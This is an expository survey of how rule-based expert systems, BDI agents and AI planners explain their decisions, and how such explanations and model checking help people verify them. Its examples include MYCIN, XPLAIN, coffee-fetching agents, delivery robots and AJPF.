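When the system fails to prove that l1 is lit, the light may still be on, because the knowledge base may be incomplete. *Whynot?*, in the manual for the textbook's rule language AILog, gives two possible reasons why a query fails when it should have succeeded. Either a rule for the query exists but something in its body fails, or the rule is missing. The "whynot" query lets the user go through the rules that could have proved the atom and see where each one failed.

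*Knowledge-Level Debugging* works through a case in which l1 is on and switch s2 is down, but nobody has told the system about the switch. There is one rule for lit_l1, and it fails because the system cannot prove live_l1. That in turn fails because it cannot prove live_w0. There are two rules for live_w0:

live_w0 ← live_w1 ∧ up_s2

live_w0 ← live_w2 ∧ down_s2

Both rules fail, and nothing in the knowledge base indicates which one should have succeeded. The user has to look at the switch. It is down, so she follows the second rule. The system can prove live_w2, but the rule fails because there is no fact or rule for down_s2. She fixes this by adding down_s2 as a fact.

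Even this small house has two routes to w0, and a large knowledge base may have more failed routes than anyone can read. *WhyNot* describes a debugging tool that generates a small set of plausible partial proofs. The paper also lists causes of failure other than a missing rule, including a fault in the reasoning program and a query that made no sense.

A "whynot" query concerns a conclusion that the system did not reach. This differs from asking why the system chose one action over another, because both actions may have been available and the answer may depend on the system's preferences.

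### What the user does not see

The textbook notes that these replies stay at the knowledge level, meaning they contain only rules and facts that someone gave the system. An electrician can therefore debug the wiring rules, and a doctor can debug medical ones, without knowing how the proof procedure works.

The user also loses some information, because "how" leaves out the attempts that the system abandoned and displays only one proof at a time. Suppose the owner of the house installs a battery that feeds wire w4 as well. The system can now prove live_w4 in two ways, and "how" might display the one that goes through switch s3. That reply would be true, because the system did use that rule. But if a verifier tested it by putting the switch down, the system would still conclude that the light is lit. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the stated reason, she has to know whether there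 are other proofs. AILog has a command that asks for a different proof tree, according to *How?*, another page of the manual.

These replies also cannot show that the reasoning program itself is sound. When a branch ends in a fact or rule that someone supplied, the system cannot give any reason to believe it. This last gap caused the most trouble in medicine.

### MYCIN and the order of its questions

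MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. Randall Davis developed its explanation facility in connection with TEIRESIAS, his program for building and maintaining sets of rules like MYCIN's. The facility kept a history of each consultation and could replay parts of it in English. This works well for a program that reasons with rules, but a replay of a long calculation would explain much less, because a list of multiplications does not show what they were for.

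*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types "why" three times. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, which will help determine whether he has received corticosteroids, and in turn what is causing his meningitis. The doctor then answers no. After the consultation, the doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. It replies that Rule 543 could have used this information, but that it had already concluded from the doctor's answer that the patient had not received any. A doctor who knows that the patient is taking steroids can see from this exchange where the consultation went wrong.

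Clancey (2019) recalls that MYCIN's developers used the explanation system every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis. But when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, he found that the explanations accomplished surprisingly little. MYCIN treated every "why" as asking which rule contained the current goal and what that rule was for, though a student might have meant something else.

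For example, a student might want to know why MYCIN asks one question before another. One of its rules applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. Both conditions have to hold, so their order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checks them in the order in which they appear. This rule therefore never leads it to ask whether a four-year-old is an alcoholic. Whoever wrote the rule put age first for that reason, but the rule doesn't record it. In other cases, there is no reason to record. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because one rule has a lower number. A trace looks the same whether or not someone had a reason for the order.

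The order in which MYCIN tries its rules can also affect its conclusion. Rule 86 applies when it is not known whether an organism needs oxygen and the culture is more than two days old. MYCIN tries this rule only after the ordinary rules about oxygen, so "not known" means that those rules have all failed. If MYCIN tried Rule 86 first, the "not known" condition would hold even when another rule would have supplied the answer. A verifier therefore needs to know when MYCIN tries the rule to tell what the rule does.

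*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger) describes a reorganised version of MYCIN that represents its diagnostic strategy separately, as rules about which medical rules to apply. One of these rules is for pursuing any unusual causes of a disease, and it comes after the rule for common causes. This time the order is deliberate, and the program has a record that it matters. Recovering such strategies from MYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote its rules.

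### The tetracycline rule

In 1975, soon after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay about a single rule, which his 1983 paper gives as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the rule's words meant but could not understand why it was correct.

Tetracycline is an antibiotic. In a young child it settles in the growing bones, and it can permanently blacken the teeth. None of this is in the rule. Suppose that MYCIN rejects the drug for a girl of five, and assume for the example that it checks for such prohibitions before it works out any doses. Someone who asks why may want any of three answers:

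| Kind of answer | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which rules did the system use? | The patient is five, and a rule excludes tetracycline for patients under eight |
| Strategy | Why did it apply them in this order? | Working out the dose of a drug that it will then reject would be a waste of effort |
| Justification | Why is the rule right? | The drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth |

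MYCIN could give a trace of the rules it had used, but not the justification for them. The trace is enough to check that the program followed its rules, but a verifier needs the justification to know when a rule might do harm. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because it discolours their teeth. Clancey points out that the infection might kill the child, whereas tetracycline will not. If no other drug would work, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can break it and accept the discoloured teeth. MYCIN would follow the rule, and its trace would not show that this patient was an exception.

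Some of MYCIN's rules hardly need justifying, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Rules based on a disease process need more justification, which can go on indefinitely, so where to stop depends on who is asking. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken teeth. Someone could ask why it settles in the bones, and a few answers later the discussion would reach chemical bonding. Clancey thought that most people would be satisfied once they heard about the damage to teeth, because they already know why it is undesirable.

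A justification can also satisfy people and be false. Medical students long learned that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule, which is useful for diagnosis. Doctors often could not tell Clancey why the rules they followed were correct. When they did give reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively enough that he doubted they had been using those reasons. A justification collected from an expert and stored may therefore have nothing to do with how the expert arrived at the rule.

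The numbers in MYCIN's rules raise a similar problem. Rule 543 concludes that *E. coli* may be causing the infection, with a certainty factor of 0.4. Clancey found that such factors generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment, though they look like measures of belief alone. Nobody can separate the belief from the preference by reading the rule. If a better treatment made the infection less dangerous, someone might have to change the number even though the evidence for *E. coli* was the same.

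### XPLAIN

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) looked for a way to keep the justifications. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have answered the question, because its explanation routines only translated its code and traces into English.

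Its reply to "why" had the same limitation. If a user asked why it was asking for the blood calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step in checking sensitivities, as a step in beginning therapy. It could not explain why calcium mattered. Its programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

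A programmer could add the missing reasons as prepared text. But someone might later change the code and forget the text, and the program would then give reasons for something it no longer does. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, avoids this by writing the program itself and keeping a record of how it did so:

1. It starts with a goal, such as anticipating digitalis poisoning.
2. It finds a general principle for reaching that goal. In this case, the principle is to reduce the dose if the patient has some condition that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug would also cause.
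3. It searches a causal model of the heart for conditions that fit. High calcium and low potassium both do, because they increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, and so does digitalis. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
4. It writes an instruction for each condition, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose".
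5. It records which goal and principle each instruction came from, and repeats the process with more specific goals until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out directly.

When a user asks the finished program why it is requesting the potassium level, it can look up this record. It then displays an explanation that it is anticipating digitalis poisoning, describes the causal connection between potassium, digitalis and fibrillation, and adds that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. These reasons produced the instruction to check potassium. If someone deleted the effect of potassium from the causal model and ran XPLAIN again, the new program would not check potassium on these grounds.

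Knowing the reason for an instruction can also reveal a mistake. The old program checked six factors, including thyroid function and advanced age, and its explanation described each as a sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout's group later decided that thyroid function and advanced age did not belong on the list, because they tend to slow the body's removal of the drug rather than make the patient more sensitive to it. Nobody could have learned this from the old explanation, which described all six in the same words.

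XPLAIN's justifications still depend on the causal model, which people write and can get wrong. They also do not show how to combine adjustments. The reasons for reducing a digitalis dose for high calcium and for low potassium do not determine whether a patient with both should have one reduction or two (the answer is two). XPLAIN treats this as a separate problem that needs its own principle.

By 1993 Clancey no longer believed that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct. He held that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to call a justification a design rationale, and thought it should mention what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. A design rationale for the tetracycline rule might state the assumption that another effective drug would be available, and a verifier could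 then check whether one is available at the hospital that wants to use the system.

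## Why this action rather than that one

Someone who asks a robot why it did something often expected it to do something else. In the question "why did you take the south corridor rather than the north one?", the fact is what the robot did, taking the south corridor, and the foil is the alternative, taking the north one. The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A contrastive explanation gives only what made the difference between the fact and the foil.

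The same action can need a different answer for each foil:

| Why did you take the south corridor rather than... | Answer |
|---|---|
| taking the north corridor? | The north corridor passes the stairway, and I prefer to keep clear of stairs |
| waiting at the junction? | I had a parcel to deliver |
| going to the charger? | My battery was nearly full |

All three answers can be true, but someone who wondered about the charger learns nothing from hearing about the stairs. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed social science research on explanation. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) summarises his view that explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened rather than another), selected (they give only some of the reasons) and social (they explain in conversation). People often leave the foil unspoken, so whoever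 answers has to guess it.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, points out that contrastive questions differ from counterfactual ones. A contrastive question is about something the robot did, while a counterfactual one, such as "What would you have done if there had been no stairs?", is about something that did not happen. But a verifier can use a counterfactual to test a contrastive answer. If the stairs made the difference, a robot whose map shows no stairs should take the north corridor.

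### Goal-plan trees

Winikoff's method is for BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing). It uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of all the ways the agent can reach a goal. The tree has actions at the bottom and goals above them. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one branch, so the agent has a choice. A branch can also have a condition that determines when it is available.

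The tree has three types of choice, and only a free choice can reveal a preference. In a free choice, the agent can take any available branch. In an ordered choice, it takes the first available branch on a list. In an exclusive choice, no more than one branch is ever available.

The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, who imagine an academic looking for coffee while visiting another university. The agent has a free choice between three sources:

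| Source | Available if | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (free but poor) | There is a staff card to use | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office (free and decent) | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee |
| Shop (good but expensive) | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Getting a staff card involves another free choice, because the agent can fetch its own card or borrow a colleague's.

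### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

Winikoff's method answers with three kinds of factor, which it takes from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own behaviour. They are desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing expresses a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, and in the tree it takes the form of a preference for one branch over another. The method collects the factors as follows:

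1. For desires, it moves up the tree from the action and collects the goals on the way. It leaves out any goal that is only a choice between branches, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". This gives one factor: the agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. These are the preconditions of the action and of any earlier actions, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about, and the conditions on the branches that lead to the action. This gives two factors: the agent had its own card, and there was a staff card to use.
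3. At each free choice, it collects the beliefs that ruled out other branches. This gives one factor: Ann was not in her office.
4. At each free choice, it records a preference for the branch the agent took over every other branch that was available. This gives two factors: the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The answer therefore includes six factors. All of them are relevant to the action, but someone who only wants to know why the agent did not borrow a card has to work out which ones explain that.

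### How the foil shortens the answer

Now suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?" The method finds the closest common ancestor of the two actions, which is the lowest goal in the tree with both beneath it. Here that goal is getting a staff card. The agent's reasons for wanting a card at all apply to both actions, so the method drops them. It keeps what it finds at the closest common ancestor and on the branch from there down to the fact.

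This leaves two factors, as Winikoff shows. The agent had its own card, and it preferred that card to a colleague's. We can apply the same definitions to another foil, going to the shop, which gives a very different result:

| Factor | Rather than a colleague's card | Rather than going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
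| There was a staff card to use | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

The closest common ancestor of fetching the card and going to the shop is the goal of getting coffee, at the top of the tree, so the method drops nothing. Ann's absence is irrelevant to why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop, but it stays in the answer because the method keeps every branch that the agent could not take at that choice, not only the branch containing the foil. A contrastive answer can therefore include factors that made no difference to the contrast.

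The method also drops the preconditions of actions that came before the one being asked about. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the earliest action that surprised them, so they already accept everything before it. This is reasonable for an onlooker, but a verifier who works backwards from an accident may ask about the last action first, before forming an opinion about the earlier ones.

A valid foil is an action that the agent did not perform but could have performed in place of the fact. A program would have to explore the agent's possible runs to check this exactly. Winikoff's simpler test requires the fact and the foil to be possible first actions on different branches of the same choice. Going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching the card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first.

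If the person does not state a foil, the method finds the answer for each valid foil and combines the answers. Going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching the card, so the combined answer again includes all six factors. The agent's next action, going to the kitchen, has no valid foil, because the agent had already chosen the kitchen when it went for its card. Someone who first notices the agent on its way to the kitchen would have to ask why it fetched the card to find out why it is not going to the shop.

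### Whether the preference is real

The valuings are the least certain part of these answers. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, each source of coffee has a recorded quality, cost and distance, and the agent's preferences depend on these. The approach builds on a model of plan selection from *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues. An agent that goes to the shop can explain that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If it first went to Ann's office and found that she had left, its answer also includes that failed attempt.

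In two surveys, people favoured explanations that included preferences. In the first, which Winikoff and colleagues describe, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour. They favoured the ones that combined preferences with beliefs, or that stated a specific preference such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". In the second, about a software assistant, a preference was the element most strongly linked to a high ranking. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

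However, the 2026 method infers a preference whenever the agent took one available branch instead of another, even if no preference was recorded. In Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, this inference could easily be false. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues explain in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* that when several plans apply, Gwendolen by default picks the one that comes first in the program. If a programmer happened to type the kitchen plan above the shop plan, the agent would go to the kitchen, and a tree that represented this as a free choice would produce the answer that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. MYCIN's rules presented the same difficulty, because their order sometimes had a reason and sometimes did not.

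An agent's answer can mistakenly present the order of two plans in its program as a preference. Representing the choice as an ordered one avoids this, because the answer then contains no preference. A verifier who doubts a stated preference can also swap the two plans and run the program again. If the agent now chooses the other plan, the stated preference only reflected their order.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, leave preferences out and look for the event that ruled out the foil. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it did so rather than get one from the fridge. Their program answers in four steps:

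1. It searches the log for the plan that produced the order. This plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it.
2. It searches the robot's program for plans that include getting a beer. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the robot followed.
3. It compares the conditions of the two plans and finds that getting a beer requires one to be in the fridge.
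4. It searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false. This was the moment at the fridge when the robot lost its belief that there was beer in it.

The owner gets a reason and the point in the log where she can check it. If there was in fact a beer in the fridge, she knows the fault is in the robot's perception and can start looking there.

The search can stop too early, though. In another example, a vehicle turns left rather than right, and the search stops at the event that ruled out the right turn, when the vehicle removed its belief that right was the chosen route. That explanation is true but not very informative, because the vehicle removed the belief in response to a report of heavy traffic, which appears earlier in the log. Davies and Esfandiari also acknowledge that if both plans were applicable, their program cannot always explain why the agent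 preferred one unless the system that runs the agent records how it chose.

### What shorter answers do for readers

To measure how much a foil shortens an answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. For every action in a tree, a program simulated a run that included it and compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. When full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same as the full ones grew longer.

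Winikoff then ran a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group of participants received full explanations of what the system did, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because participants failed attention checks and 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent. This left 104, or about 35 in each group.

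Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system. This doesn't change the direction of the result, because both figures are lower than either contrastive median.

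The third group received no explanation, and its median trust ratings were 3.33 and 3.5. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than this. Winikoff writes in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust, but that difference was not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who received a full explanation were significantly less likely than people who received none to believe that the system had done what it should. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex.

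Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, full explanations in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. The cases where they preferred full explanations show what can go wrong when a program picks the foil. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula". The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had this alternative in mind. The explanation also left out that the first side was ready.

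In one example, a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would probably wonder why it was not flying to the rescuer. The reason, a low battery, appeared only in the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting the user specify the foil, the alternative that the action is compared with.

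### Trust as a measure

None of these results shows that the explanations help anyone verify a system. Winikoff treats the two systems in his survey as trustworthy, so more trust was the right response. If the drone had been faulty, an explanation that raised trust would have done harm. Suppose its battery sensor was stuck on "low", so it flew to the charging station every few minutes. Its program would give the same contrastive explanation as the program of a drone whose battery was really low, and the explanation would be just as likely to raise people's trust.

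Participants also rated their own understanding, but people can feel they understand a system even when they cannot predict what it will do. A more useful experiment for verification would show people both sound and faulty systems and count how often they can tell them apart, with and without explanations. Guo and colleagues did something similar with their two classifiers.

Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues that comes closer to such a test. People who received contrastive explanations did not understand the vehicle significantly better than people who received ordinary answers to "why" questions, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. An answer about who was accountable can be wrong, unlike a rating of trust, so the experimenters could measure whether the explanation helped.

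### Asking a planner

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It uses a model that lists the possible actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The programmer writes out the alternatives in a goal-plan tree in advance, but a planner may have a huge number of possible plans and normally returns only one. A program therefore has to construct the alternative plan, the foil, before anyone can compare the two.

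In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni list questions that a planner should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "Why didn't you do something else?", "Why is your plan better than mine?" and "Why can't you do that?" They reject the answer that an action "got me closer to the goal", since this is true of almost any action in a sensible plan. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that users need to try out alternative actions and compare the resulting plans, rather than be given the steps of the algorithm in plain language or the scores that the planner gave to different states.

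Krarup and colleagues develop this idea in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). Their method turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the planner's model, and the planner solves the restricted problem as usual. The method checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model, and the user compares it with the original plan.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a depot with a coffee for an office and a parcel for a laboratory. The depot is 10 metres from the office and 30 metres from the laboratory, and the office and the laboratory are 25 metres apart. The planner minimises the total distance, so it plans to deliver the coffee first. A user asks, "Why did you deliver the coffee first rather than the parcel?" The method adds the constraint that the robot must deliver the parcel before the coffee, and the planner returns a second plan.

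| Plan | Total distance | Distance travelled before the parcel arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | 10 + 25 = 35 metres | 35 metres |
| Parcel first | 30 + 25 = 55 metres | 30 metres |

The answer is that delivering the parcel first would add 20 metres. This may satisfy the user, or it may show that her goal differs from the planner's. If the parcel contains a blood sample, she may care only about how soon it arrives, and by that measure her plan is better by 5 metres. Fox and colleagues suggest that when the user and the planner use different measures, the answer might point this out. Here the planner has met its requirement, so her question has exposed a validation problem.

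According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), an explanation should establish either that the planner could not have produced the foil or that the foil is no better than the actual plan. If the robot's battery lasts for only 50 metres, no plan can deliver the parcel first and still complete both deliveries. But a planner's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists. Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically poor at proving that a problem has no solution, and suggest using model checking for this.

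The comparison of costs is only as good as the planner. Every plan that satisfies the constraint is also a plan for the original problem, so

cost of the cheapest plan with the constraint ≥ cost of the cheapest plan without it

If the planner always finds the shortest route, the foil can never be shorter. But many planners stop at a plan that is good enough. If the constrained plan is shorter than the original, the user learns that the planner missed a better option. The planner might also do badly on the constrained problem, for example by sending the robot back to the depot between deliveries, for a total of 30 + 30 + 10 = 70 metres. The user would then hear that her idea adds 35 metres, when it actually adds 20.

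Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations cannot directly answer questions about the planning process, but help to reconcile the user's model of the problem with the planner's. Whether the cost difference also determined the choice depends on the planner. If the planner always returns the cheapest plan, it did, because making the coffee-first plan more expensive than the alternative would have changed what the robot did. If the planner stops at the first acceptable plan, it might have chosen coffee first because the office comes before the laboratory in a list. The cost comparison would then help someone check this choice but not predict the next one.

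Users often need more than one comparison. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) lets them add further constraints to any of the alternative plans, which produces a tree of plans. For instance, after seeing the 55-metre plan, the user could ask for one that delivers the parcel first and also avoids the corridor by the stairs.

Recent work extends the method and changes how it presents the results. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies it to hybrid systems, in which quantities such as battery charge change continuously between actions. The paper measures the difference between two plans in several ways, including which actions the alternative adds. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* describes an algorithm that compares stored knowledge about two plans and reports only the differences, to produce shorter accounts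 than an earlier algorithm did.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) puts a language model between the user and the planning software. The user can insist on certain goals, and if they conflict, the model explains which ones she could give up. With a battery that lasts 50 metres, for example, she could have both deliveries, or have the parcel first but no coffee. The model's instructions restrict it to the information supplied and state that this does not include how much each goal is worth to the user. They also state that the user cannot see the list of conflicts the model is working from, so she has no direct way to check whether it has followed its instructions. A verifier should have access to that list to compare it with the model's explanations.

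### Rules that the alternative would have broken

Comparing distances helps little when an alternative was rejected because it is wrong. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that explains its choices by the rules that other choices would have broken. In the paper's example, a robot is shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule against leaving the shop with anything it has not bought, and a less important rule to leave with both items.

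The agent counts how many objects violate each rule. The rule against stealing has a higher priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a theft. Its main options score as follows:

| What the robot could do | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses as well | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

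The robot buys the glasses. If the user asks why it did not leave with everything, the program constructs an alternative trajectory, a sequence of actions that would have had this result, and compares the violations. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes picking up both items, paying for the watch and leaving. If she asks which rules this would have broken, it replies that it would have left with glasses it had not bought.

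If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, the program finds an alternative that is just as good. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and when asked how, it describes buying the watch. This answer is honest about the tie, whereas a method that infers a preference from every free choice would report that the robot preferred the glasses. The program can also reject a question. If the user asks why the robot did not buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses, and if she asks why it did not buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.

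However, Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the agent has already found the best way to satisfy its rules, so their program does not check whether the alternative would have been better. If a programming error led the robot to leave with nothing, a verifier would want to know that buying the watch would have broken fewer rules, but the program cannot give that answer. A separate program could solve this by counting the violations in both trajectories without assuming that the actual one is best.

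Somebody also has to decide which rules matter more. Kasenberg and his colleagues set the priorities by hand. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, study a robot for the care of elderly people that gets its priorities from ethicists' judgements. The ethicists judge which of two actions is preferable in particular cases, and a learning program derives a principle that agrees with all their judgements. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and under the principle, the differences between two actions' scores determine which is preferable.

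For example, suppose a patient refuses her medication, and the robot can either notify a supervisor or leave her alone. Suppose also that notifying scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting her autonomy, while leaving her alone scores −1 and 1. The differences are

harm: 1 − (−1) = 2

autonomy: −1 − 1 = −2

The robot will notify the supervisor if one clause of the principle ranks an action above another whenever the difference for harm is at least 2 and the difference for autonomy is at least −2. This preference is contrastive because the principle always compares two actions. The original robot could not explain its choices, since much of the knowledge behind them was only implicit in its program. Liao and colleagues represent this knowledge as arguments that support or attack one another, so that the robot can explain why it selected one action and rejected another. A verifier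 can then examine the deciding clause and the cases it came from. The principle matches the ethicists' judgment in every case they considered, but it may still be wrong about a pair of actions that none of them considered.

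## From one explained action to every possible run

An answer to a query is about one choice in one run, but most requirements cover every run. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a robot with only two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is one.

Suppose someone sees this robot following a path and asks why. It can truthfully reply that it believed there was a path. This does not reveal what the robot would do if it also believed there was an obstacle. Both plans would then apply, and the robot's choice would depend on which one has priority. But two yes-or-no beliefs give only four situations, so a program can try them all:

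| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | If the obstacle plan has priority | If the path plan has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Follows the path |

The requirement is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The last row shows that the robot violates this requirement if the path plan has priority. Dennis reports that this is typical of the errors her method finds, in which a programmer has not correctly specified what the agent should do when several things happen at once.

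The method is model checking, applied directly to the agent's program. It requires an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

### A small agent on top

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in their earlier *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a common design with three layers, each of which needs its own kind of check:

| Layer | In an unmanned aircraft | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses a destination and responds to faults | Formal verification |
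| Control | The autopilot, which flies the route | Mathematical analysis and tests in simulation |
| Hardware | Engines and sensors | Tests in the real environment |

The control layer works with exact quantities, but the agent rarely needs them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a satellite system in which an intermediate component turns sensor readings into beliefs. The control system might register a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent receives only the information that a thruster is broken. There are infinitely many possible pressures, but the agent either has this belief or does not, so a program can check both cases.

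### Plans in Gwendolen

Fisher and his co-authors write their agents in Gwendolen. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, which is usually a new goal or belief; a guard, which states what the agent must believe for the plan to apply; and a body, which lists what the agent then does. One of the plans for a robot that searches a grid of squares for earthquake survivors is, in words:

- **Trigger:** the robot has the goal of being able to leave the area.
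- **Guard:** it believes it is in a certain square, does not believe there is a human there, does not believe the whole area is empty, and believes that some other square is unchecked.
- **Body:** it records the present square as empty, replaces its belief about where it is with the new square, and moves there.

If someone asks why the robot moved, the trigger and guard give the answer. The plan also has the robot record that it is in the new square before giving the command to move. If its wheels spin on loose rubble, the robot may therefore believe it has searched a square it never reached.

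### How AJPF explores the runs

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is the model checker for these programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine. Whenever the run could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder tries one continuation, then returns to the same point and tries the others. Because Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can check the agent's actual code without anyone having to build a simplified model first.

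AJPF still needs a substitute for the outside world. The verifier lists the perceptions that the agent could receive and writes a small environment that supplies them at random. AJPF treats each random choice as a branch and follows every branch. For example, Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four possible perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations each time the agent acts, and 16³ = 4,096 sequences over three actions. If any run violates the requirement, AJPF returns it as a counterexample.

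In the crossing example, robot D stops only if it believes both that a person is on the crossing and that the lamp is on. Suppose the requirement is that a robot stops whenever it believes a person is there. AJPF would supply all four combinations of person and lamp and return the run in which there is a person but the lamp is off, and D drives on.

Robot B, which has no beliefs about people, would pass. Dennis and colleagues find the possible perceptions by examining the agent's program and the component that supplies its beliefs, so AJPF would never give B the perception that a person is there. The verifier can catch this by also checking that B believes a person is there in at least one run.

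### The central requirement

AJPF's requirements combine a logic of time with symbols for the agent's state of mind:

| Symbol | How to read it |
|---|---|
| B p | The agent believes p |
| G p | The agent has the goal p |
| I p | The agent intends p, meaning that it has the goal p and has selected a plan for it |
| A p | The agent's most recent action was p |
| ¬p | Not p |
| p ∧ q | p and q |
| p ∨ q | p or q, or both |
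| p ⇒ q | If p, then q |
| □p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later moment |

Fisher and colleagues express their central requirement as

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

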